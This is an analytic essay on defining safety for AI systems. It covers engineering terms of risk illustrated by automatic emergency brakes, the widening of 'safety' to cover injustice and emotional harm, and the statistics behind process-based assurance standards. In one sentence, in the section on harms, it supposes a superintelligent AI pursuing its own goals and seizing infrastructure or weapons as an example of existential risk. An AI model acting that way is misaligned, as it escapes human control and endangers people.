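# Defining safety for AI systems: when process and assurance work counts as safety work

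## What do safety, process and assurance mean in engineering?

In engineering, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers have used some version of that definition since the 1970s, and for most of that time they meant physical harm: injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. People now also apply the word to artificial intelligence, from the image recognisers in cars to the large language models behind chatbots. Its meaning has widened to include more kinds of harm and more kinds of work, such as testing, documentation and managing a whole system from first design to retirement. Some people doubt that this work counts as safety work, because much of it doesn't change the system. The dispute is hard to follow without the older engineering vocabulary, most of which can be explained using a car's brakes.

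### Harm, hazard and risk

An automatic emergency brake stops a car when its driver does not. In one common design, a radar detects objects ahead, a camera photographs them, and a neural network (a program that learns from example images instead of following hand-written rules, as older software did) classifies each one as a pedestrian or not. The car brakes if a pedestrian is on a collision course. Nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States have emergency braking, and current versions can typically detect pedestrians, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute. SMIRK, an open-source version for country roads, exists only in a driving simulator, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its complete safety documentation in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).

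The standard definitions come from ISO and IEC, the two bodies behind most international engineering standards. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ("Tolerable" and "acceptable" are synonyms there.)

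For the brake, the obvious harm is a pedestrian's injury or death. Borg and colleagues held a workshop and identified two hazards. The system might fail to brake for a person, which they call a missed pedestrian, or brake hard for nothing, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, with a high risk of death, but noted that the driver can still step on the brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The protective device itself creates this hazard, and ISO/IEC tell drafters to watch for measures against one risk that produce another, intolerable one.

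Combining probability and severity requires a convention. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, uses a grid with four grades of severity and six of probability. It rates a catastrophic mishap that is so unlikely that nobody expects to see it as a Medium risk, and gives the same rating to a negligible mishap that happens often. Because such different risks can get the same grade, there is reason to consider severity and probability separately as well as the combined grade.

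The same standard defines safety in absolute terms, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. By that definition, no machine with moving parts would be safe. The Department of Defense introduces acceptable risk only in a separate term, "system safety", which it defines as applying engineering and management principles to achieve acceptable risk within the limits of cost, time and usefulness.

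### Who decides what is acceptable

The idea that safety is a judgement about risk owes much to William Lowrance, whose 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk* came from a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Public safety*, an editorial on the book in the magazine *Physics Today*, Davis (1976) wrote that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, not evaluate safety, and that the public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose tests show that an automatic brake will fail to stop for one pedestrian in a thousand. The decision whether to sell the car would also depend on what the brake is worth to the people it saves, what a better one would cost, and who gets hit.

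Institutions differ on who decides what risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC refer to "the current values of society", cost-effectiveness and technical feasibility, and call for the tolerable level to be reviewed as technology improves. In the American military, acceptable risk is whatever risk a designated official will accept without further mitigation, though a user representative must concur before the official accepts a High or Serious risk. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that nobody should judge a risk apart from the technology's benefits, or without considering the views of everyone exposed. That last condition matters for the brake because the pedestrian bears most of the risk of a missed detection and had no part in buying the car.

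American regulators are making a judgement of this kind now. A 2024 federal rule would require much stricter performance from emergency brakes, including pedestrian detection in the dark, by September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to give major carmakers until September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA justified the extension by citing preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The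 two sides could disagree about the deadline even if they agreed on every test result.

Still, measuring and judging are less distinct than Davis made them. The American military grid puts a death and a loss of ten million dollars in the same top grade of severity, which is a value judgement built into the measurement. Similarly, when machine learning developers train several networks and pick one, the formula they use to score the candidates has to weigh missed pedestrians against false alarms. Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons that this formula encodes essential trade-offs, so the whole team needs to agree on it. Lowrance's division works well as a rule about who should have the last word, but values enter the process earlier than it implies.

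### Habli's definition of AI safety

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, extended the classic definition of safety to AI. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first six words match the definition in the first edition of the ISO/IEC guide, which took it from a 1986 guide. Habli adds the rest, and the important word is "use". Whether a pedestrian detector is safe depends on the car it is in, the roads, and how attentive the driver is. The causal path from an AI system to harm can be short, as when software controls a vehicle directly, or long, as when a doctor reads an AI system's suggestion and then makes the decision.

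Habli also gives a second wording, *protection* from unacceptable risk. The first wording describes a condition and the second a capability. Habli regards them as interwoven because the protection is there to produce the condition. However, either can exist without the other. On a private track with no pedestrians, a car with no emergency brake poses no unacceptable risk to pedestrians, so the condition holds without any protection. A car with an elaborate emergency brake that works poorly at night has protection, but people crossing in front of it then may still face an unacceptable risk. A company that lists its safeguards has described protection but has not shown that the condition holds.

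Habli goes further than Lowrance on risk, though not quite consistently. Habli accepts that risk has an objective, measurable side, but then calls it "a social construct" and denies that it is an objective truth to be calculated. The more defensible, modest reading is that risk estimates rest on inputs nobody knows well, such as the quality of the training data or how people will actually use the tool. Habli's account of harm starts with physical and psychological harm, but holds that discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions matter just as much, whether or not they fall under "safety". Habli wants assurance to take account of them where they are causally relevant. Engineers also distinguish harm by intent, treating unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security matter.

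The definition is hardest to apply when an AI system has no fixed purpose, because the risks are difficult to identify without a stated use. An engineer can list the hazards of an emergency brake because everyone knows what the brake is for. Habli points out that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and that the companies that build products on those models usually lack the access they need to estimate how likely harm is.

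### Functional safety, and why reliability is something else

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a device doing the right thing at the right moment. Its main international standard is IEC 61508. An introductory guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses the example of an electric motor that can overheat. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get too hot is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. Similarly, a car's emergency brake is functional safety, but a bonnet that gives way when it strikes a person is not.

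Hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do, and risk assessment determines how dependably it must do it. In IEC's example, a machine has a spinning blade under a hinged cover, and the blade must stop within one second if someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres. The required dependability depends on how severe the injury would be and how often people lift the cover. IEC (2022) describes a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that makes the accident 80 times less frequent, but no less deadly, extends the expected interval to 10 × 80 = 800 years.

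A system can be unsafe even when none of its parts fail, and machine learning makes this easy to see. Carmakers use one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards that come from malfunctions, and another, ISO 21448, for hazards that come from a system working as intended. Borg and colleagues note that a system can satisfy the standard on malfunctions and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings badly. For example, a network that never recognises people in dark coats is unsafe, even though it has not broken down and reliably does the same thing every time. Unreliability, meanwhile, is often harmless. A seat heater that works one morning in three annoys its owner but hurts nobody. Even the emergency brake can tolerate some unreliability. SMIRK analyses ten images a second, and its requirements allow the network to miss a pedestrian in one image out of five, since the next image arrives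 a tenth of a second later.

### Lowering a risk and knowing that it is low

Suppose a team finds that its automatic brake performs poorly after dark and retrains the network on thousands of night-time images. This is risk reduction, because pedestrians are at less risk if the training works. The team then spends a week driving the retrained car at dummies on a dark test track. The tests don't change the car, but they change how much the team knows about it and how confident others can reasonably be in it. This kind of testing is assurance, which is work that produces justified confidence in a claim about a system.

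The Department of Defense treats these activities as separate steps in its safety process. One step is to reduce the risk, the next is to verify and validate the reduction, and then the responsible official accepts the remaining risk. In practice the steps affect each other, because designers go back to work when a test fails. A test lowers a risk only if someone decides to act on the result, by changing the car, restricting where it may drive or not selling it.

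Verification and validation are the two standard kinds of checking. Verification compares a system with its specification. For example, one of SMIRK's requirements is that the network should miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and verifying it means measuring the miss rate. Validation checks that the system does what its users need. A brake can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification left something out. Under ISO 21448, verification deals with dangerous situations that the developers already know about, and validation is a search for those they have not thought of.

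The evidence from this work is also of two kinds. Product evidence concerns the system, such as SMIRK's detection rates on test images or its behaviour in simulated crossings. Process evidence concerns how people built it. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, one of the requirements document and one of the plan for the data. Reviewers read each document alone, met to compare findings, and later checked that the problems had been fixed. The team also kept logs of how it generated the data and developed the model. Process evidence does not show directly that the brake works, but engineers accept it partly because nobody can test every behaviour of a complex system. The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. A good score on the test images means little if those images influenced the training, and engineers need a record of the process to show that they did not.

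A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Habli values the format because engineers have to write down reasoning that would otherwise stay in their heads, so others can question the assumptions and ask whether the evidence is enough. SMIRK's safety case follows a method from the University of York and rests on 34 items, including requirements, data sets, logs, test results and the trained network. It covers only one machine-learning component under a narrow set of conditions in a simulator, and SMIRK's makers insist that it should never be put in a real vehicle.

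### One word for a property, a field and a kind of work

"Safety" can refer to a property of a system ("this brake is safe on country roads"), a field of research ("AI safety") or a kind of work ("safety testing"). The Department of Defense uses separate terms: "safety" for the condition, "system safety" for the work and "system safety engineering" for the discipline. In talk about AI, "safety" usually covers all three, which makes it easy to give one the credit that belongs to another. A company can do a great deal of safety work on a system that remains unsafe, and the seat heater may be safe although no one did any safety work on it. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the brake is safe, whether the week on the test track was aimed at safety, and whether that week made any pedestrian safer.

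In their guide, ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, because readers are likely to take them as a promise that there is no risk. They recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

In AI, by contrast, people have broadened the term "safety" to cover more harms and more activities. Habli and McDermid (2024) ask whether safety engineers can realistically take on the moral, social and economic harms of AI, and Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the concept has already stretched to cover them. The broader range of activities has a precedent in engineering, since the American military has for years counted plans, reviews and tracking systems as system safety. But that paperwork is based on a list of identified hazards,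 each with an estimate of its risk, whereas much of the testing and documentation that people now call AI safety work starts without such a list.

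## Which harms has the word safety come to cover?

Words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam traced this in six terms: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Each had spread outward to new kinds of behaviour ("horizontal creep") and downward to milder behaviour ("vertical creep"). Fearnley and Habli argue that the same has happened to "safety" in AI.

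Bullying is a clear example of concept creep. In the 1970s, according to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021), the word meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. It now also covers adults at work and abuse online (horizontal creep), and acts that are unintended, happen once or target an equal (vertical creep). Haslam expected such changes to have mixed effects. Calling parental neglect "abuse" helps people recognise it as a problem, but a word that covers minor harms may also make the worst ones sound minor.

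### From injury to injustice, extinction and mood

Fearnley and Habli take the engineering definition of safety as their baseline, and count severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as harm to health. They chose this definition because industrial standards such as IEC 61508 use it, engineers broadly agree on what it means, and much AI safety work borrows its methods from safety engineering. They attribute the wider range of harms now covered by the word mainly to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system follows fixed rules within well-defined boundaries, whereas a chatbot can talk to anyone about anything.

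They find that safety has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice is harm that unfair social structures do to whole groups or institutions. Their examples include hiring, lending and criminal justice software that disadvantages people because of race or gender, and AI-generated propaganda that undermines trust in democracy. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, listed "systemic discrimination" among the matters relevant to safety. An example of existential risk is a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals and takes control of infrastructure or weapons.

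Safety has expanded vertically, to milder harms, and now includes emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli's examples are chatbots that leave users anxious or depressed, and social media feeds that encourage compulsive use. They think this expansion comes largely from concern for vulnerable people, since an effect that is mild for most users can be serious for a few. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proposing a class of safety concerns about human emotion, including the slow reshaping of what a person feels, even if that person doesn't regard the change as harmful.

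The evidence for concept creep is weaker in AI than in psychology. Haslam and colleagues cite an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that the use of "addiction" had shifted from drugs towards activities such as gaming. A meta-analysis of the editions of psychiatrists' diagnostic manual from 1980 to 2013 found no general loosening of the criteria, although critics had complained of it for years. Fearnley and Habli rely on quotations from institutes and researchers. The quotations show that many people now use "safety" in a broad sense, but not how much usage has changed.

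Existential risk also fits their scheme badly. Human extinction would be the largest possible harm to human health, so it falls within the baseline. Fearnley and Habli reply that people who worry about existential risk also worry about losing human agency and the capacity to create meaning. That is true of some of them, but the fear that everyone will die is still a fear of physical harm. Unlike car crashes, human extinction has no record of past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

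*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the phrase "AI safety" from worries in the mid-2000s about superintelligence, through research on preventing accidents in machine learning, to its use today as an umbrella term. On that account, the phrase covered extinction first and algorithmic bias only later. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagrees. She told the journalist Reed Albergotti, for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), that the founding work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition and that the British institute tried to narrow it.

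Safety science has no single fixed list of harms either. Its engineers first define the losses they want to prevent, then look for ways a system could cause them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) works within this tradition. It counts lost jobs, lost freedoms and damage to dignity as harms of AI, but rejects talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems. Whether the meaning of "safety" has broadened therefore depends on whose usage came first, and an older meaning isn't automatically better.

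### Should the word be wide?

People who favor a wide meaning of "safety" mostly object to what a narrow one would leave out. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote that the technical agenda that then dominated AI safety could not answer the critical questions, and that making advanced AI safe includes managing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. They observed that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

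The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, took a similar position before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) sorted the harms into accidents, misuse, harms in the supply chain (such as poor conditions for the workers who prepare data) and structural harms (such as a few firms gaining too much economic power). They argued that all of these could reasonably fall under "AI safety", and that a definition based on extreme risks would exclude every existing system. They also asked "safety for whom, and from what?", since faked pornography mostly hurts women and poor labour practices mostly hurt low-paid workers in the Global South.

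One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say that safety in other fields protects values people care about, and give the example "Will food stay affordable?" But whether food is affordable is a separate question from whether it is safe, and a society can care about both and still give them to different officials. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute makes a better point, that no safety-critical field ever got ahead of a technology's risks by narrowing the expertise it used. Even so, an engineer can ask a sociologist why drivers ignore warnings without counting inequality as a safety hazard.

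Critics of the wide meaning mostly want separate names for separate problems. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long focused on existential risk, told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, wanted different names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly. Albergotti argued that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, would struggle to prevent physical harm if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti also feared that political fights over diversity would damage work on bioweapons if both were called safety.

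The philosopher John Tasioulas is often placed with these critics, but his position is more mixed. At the November 2023 summit, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers human rights and the UN's development goals as well as catastrophe. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Tasioulas said the declaration stretched "safety" to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli quote this as a complaint about overload. But in his next sentence, Tasioulas hoped the stretching was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been "unduly restrictive".

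A longer article, The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration international agreement on AI safety is a good start*, explains the complaint better. It objects that the declaration lists values without any structure, since privacy is already a human right, fairness is surely part of ethics, and human oversight is a process rather than a value. It also warns that a "safety" theme can make regulation look like a technical matter for experts when the public should have a say. Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford professor commenting on the same summit, thought it had defined safety too *narrowly*, around long-term existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both could be right, since the declaration's text was broader than the summit's agenda.

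Much of this argument is about attention and money. Someone can want banks to lend fairly and still prefer not to call that safety, but if governments fund "safety", work with another name may get less. Fearnley and Habli make the same point when they call the scope of safety "inherently political".

They list two benefits of widening the term. It encourages people to look at all of a system's effects together, including how different risks interact, and it pushes the writers of safety cases to say exactly which harms they mean. The drawbacks are hostile factions within the field, a blurred boundary with ethics and governance, and "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. They take no position on whether the change is progress or decline. It seems doubtful that the wider meaning produces the second benefit. A vague term makes people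 specify their meaning only if somebody asks them to, and here they do so because a safety case requires it.

### Two proposals from safety engineers

In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024), engineers at the University of York, compared five possible scopes for their own discipline using six examples: a car that misreads stop signs, a health screening system that works less well on dark skin, a clinical tool that weakens trust in doctors' judgement, fake news that erodes confidence in regulators, racially biased sentencing advice, and AI content that undermines confidence in election results.

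| Scope | What counts | Examples included |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Ethical, legal, social, political and economic harm | All six |
| Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property or the environment | The car |
| Refined | The same outcomes, with attention to who suffers them | The car and the screening system |
| Direct causation | Also other harms that directly cause those outcomes | The same two, plus the clinical tool |
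| Comprehensive | Also other harms that contribute indirectly | The same three, plus fake news about regulators, and perhaps sentencing and elections |

Habli and McDermid prefer the last scope because they think the broad one might overwhelm existing methods and the traditional one leaves out too much. Under this scope, misinformation matters to a safety engineer because it might lead to injury, for instance if people stop believing a regulator's warnings. That keeps the discipline's purpose clear, but it treats the examples oddly. It includes fake news about regulators but only "might" include racially biased sentencing, although a longer prison term harms the prisoner directly. Sentencing is a doubtful case because liberty is not on the list of things to protect.

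In the draft paper *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose adding psychological harm to physical harm as a central concern of safety and leaving out systemic harm. They argue that systemic harms are indirect, slow to appear and dependent on politics and culture, so engineers could not identify, analyse and evaluate the risks. Psychological harm seems more manageable, partly because mental health professionals already have tools for measuring distress. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

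They deliberately set a low threshold for psychological harm, which covers any emotional or mental suffering or distress, from brief frustration to serious illness. An annoying chatbot can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. They also suggest using a bow-tie diagram, a standard engineering tool. The engineer puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. The causes go on the left, with measures to prevent the event, such as more adversarial testing. The consequences go on the right, with measures to limit them, such as a cap on how much a person can use the system.

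They conclude that safe AI is a subset of ethical AI, but this reverses the relation. If an ethical system must be safe and also meet further demands, ethical systems are a subset of safe ones. They need a different claim, that the harms relevant to safety are a subset of those relevant to ethics. Habli helped write both proposals and the paper on concept creep, so their agreement is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

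### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Both proposals assume that engineers' methods can handle some new harms but not others. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a good test of that assumption. For an automatic brake, the team identifies the hazard, grades the harm's severity, estimates its likelihood, and compares the combined risk with an agreed acceptable level.

Emotional dependence is fairly easy to identify as a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes it as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits such as self-deception. The hazard is harder to identify, because a bow-tie diagram needs a central event, and Ifländer and colleagues point out that this sort of harm can build up over weeks or months without any single faulty reply. Engineers can still identify the hazard by looking for patterns,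 if testers examine long conversations. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, treats encouraging emotional dependence as a risk to assess.

Severity can be graded roughly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, grades a user's dependence mainly by how often its signs appear and how much is at stake. The grade goes up if the chatbot has replaced a friend or partner and down if the user keeps other relationships. The American military's grid for physical accidents is also coarse, but a collision is equally bad whether or not another follows. Dependence consists partly of repetition, so an assessor who grades its severity by frequency and then multiplies that grade by frequency will count heavy use twice.

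A single scale may also hide important differences. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) grades chatbots on several dimensions and deliberately does not merge them into one measure of severity. Some failures, such as enabling self-harm, are closer to all-or-nothing.

There is too little evidence to say how likely chatbots are to make users emotionally dependent. The international report cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The signs appear in only 0.03% of messages, so a team that treated the share of messages as the share of users would underestimate the number of people affected by a factor of five. But attachment isn't the same as dependence, and the figure doesn't show whether the chatbot made people attached or people who were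 already lonely used it more. The report notes that research on chatbots and mental health has small samples and lacks long-term studies. While a brake team can drive at a dummy a hundred times in a week, a chatbot team would have to assign people at random to different versions and follow them for months, which is slow and expensive but possible.

The threshold is a deeper problem. If such a study found that a chatbot made 1,500 users in a million dependent, there would be no agreed figure to compare that with. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, holds that acceptable levels of harm must differ between settings such as education and healthcare, but the same chatbot may serve as both a tutor and a confidant. People also disagree about whether dependence is bad, though they agree that being hit by a car is. A widower who talks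 to a chatbot every evening may call it the best part of his day, while Ifländer and colleagues would allow that it could be harming him anyway. The low bar for harm in *Risk of What?* adds to the difficulty, because if even brief frustration counts as harm, deciding which harms are safety problems depends almost entirely on the acceptability test.

Engineers can still reduce the risk without a threshold. A company could limit session length for half its users and compare the two groups to learn which version was safer, though it would need a threshold to judge whether either version was safe.

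Fearnley and colleagues leave out algorithmic discrimination because they class it as systemic. Biased hiring is an awkward case for them, because the harm falls on a particular person at a particular moment. An employer can also test for it by giving hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting how often it rejects one and accepts the other, which takes far less time than following chatbot users for months.

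Severity is the harder step when assessing harms to rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that money can measure damage to property but is a poor measure of harm to a right such as freedom of expression, and discusses ranked scales as an alternative. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists discrimination among the impacts to measure, but the scales it sketches are in deaths and dollars. People are nevertheless adapting risk assessment to rights. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), for example, rates the risk to each right by how severe the harm is, whom it affects and how likely it is.

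The method fails when many systems cause the harm together. If most employers in a city buy the same hiring software, an applicant the software scores poorly may find no work anywhere, even though each employer's own assessment found the risk tolerable. Loss of trust in elections is similar, because it has thousands of sources and no single system to assess. The objection in *Risk of What?* applies to these cases, but not when one company's software rejects an applicant because of her race.

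## Why do engineers accept process as evidence of safety?

Crashes are easier to count than cases of emotional dependence, but engineers still cannot always measure how likely a crash is. The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure of critical equipment per billion hours of operation. Nobody can test software long enough to show that it meets this target, so aviation authorities rely heavily on evidence about how the developers worked.

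In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought such a strict target was reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

### How long a test would have to last

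Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt), so a long run without failures is unlikely if λ is high. The highest rate that remains plausible after a clean test is the one that would have allowed such a clean run only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20 ≈ 3, and therefore λ ≈ 3/t.

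If a system runs for t hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/t per hour. After 1,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can rule out any rate above 3 per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails. The expected wait is 114,155 years if ten copies are tested at once, and 114 years if 10,000 are.

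The same formula works for miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers. The distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, according to a passage that a NASA engineer circulated in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), a post to a system safety mailing list. The cars would also have to run the same software throughout, because changing it would create a different program to test.

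Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that software rarely has a constant failure rate. A program that counts its own runs might work 65,535 times and fail on the next, when the counter overflows. A program that mishandles 29 February could have run perfectly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then failed on the next leap day. Daniels and Tudor conclude that such calculations give people too much confidence in testing. 3/t is therefore a best case, and the true amount of testing needed is larger. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), another mailing-list post, accepts that the calculation's assumptions are normally wrong but defends it because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

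### Attempts to shorten the test

One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs had cut a program's chance of failure from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. By extending the trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing (it is a coincidence that this matches the earlier figure). Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

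Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers get them wrong. The versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007. If their failures had been independent, a three-version system would have been almost 500 times as reliable as a single version. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of the same data that put the actual improvement at 5 to 9 times.

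Faster testing is more promising. In a 2011 article looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computers had made it feasible to simulate very long periods of operation. But engineers then need to know whether they can trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each output was correct.

Some targets are also much easier to test. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand instead of per hour. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the same arithmetic, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. If the plant's designers need a lower risk, they have to provide separate protection.

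In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues for measuring reliability wherever possible. Standards are unlikely to require measurement because it is not practical for every system, so a developer who does only what they require may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### What the standards require instead

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The more a safety function must reduce a risk, the higher its level. For functions that operate continuously, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failure rates. An annex to the standard, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists how much failure-free operation would support each level at 95% confidence, based on the lowest failure rate in its band.

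| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 340 years |

Hardware engineers can estimate failure rates from records of how parts corrode and wear out. Software does not wear out, and it fails because of mistakes in its specification or design. To address these mistakes, IEC 61508 lists recommended development techniques, which become more demanding as the safety integrity level rises. A developer who uses more of them can claim a higher "systematic capability". *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion of the standard, explains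 that this grade deliberately has no probability attached.

DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, was published in 2011 as a light revision of DO-178B from 1992. It has five levels, often called design assurance levels, based on what a software failure could do to the aircraft. Developers of Level A software, whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D. For many of the 71, someone other than the author must check the work.

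A Level A team first writes plans for development, verification and record-keeping. It then refines the aircraft designers' requirements into detailed ones, and traces them to the code in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code that implements it, and every line of code must lead back to a requirement, so that the aircraft carries no unexplained software. (A trained neural network breaks this chain, because Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can trace its learned numbers to particular requirements.)

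The team writes tests from the requirements and measures how thoroughly they exercise the code. At Level A, the team must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the object is a pedestrian and is on a collision course", one test makes both conditions true, and two more each make a different condition false while the other stays true. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations, but engineers still find this very expensive for a whole aircraft.

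### Does a higher level mean fewer failures?

DO-178C cautions that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Littlewood and Strigini's unkind paraphrase of its predecessors' position was that a very low failure probability is required, but since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes an inductive gap that arises when a regulator accepts process in place of a measured failure rate. The original requirement is about how often the software will fail, while compliance with a standard gives people a reason to be confident in the software. Someone therefore has to justify the step from "the developers followed the Level A process" to "this function will fail less than once in a billion hours". Habli and colleagues think existing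 standards leave this gap open.

In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid asked whether risk really varies with safety integrity level (SIL). He found that the evidence did not support the assumption that higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider this conclusive. Fenton and Neil, in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, complained that many standards mandate techniques that nobody has shown to be useful. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what a developer may claim about a system's dependability after following the practices for a given SIL.

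Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, argued that SILs are harmful to safety and should be abandoned, and that even SIL 1 failure rates cannot practically be verified. The argument about verification holds for SIL 4 but is too strong for SIL 1 when a device is mass-produced, since a manufacturer with 100 copies could accumulate the required 3 million hours in about three and a half years.

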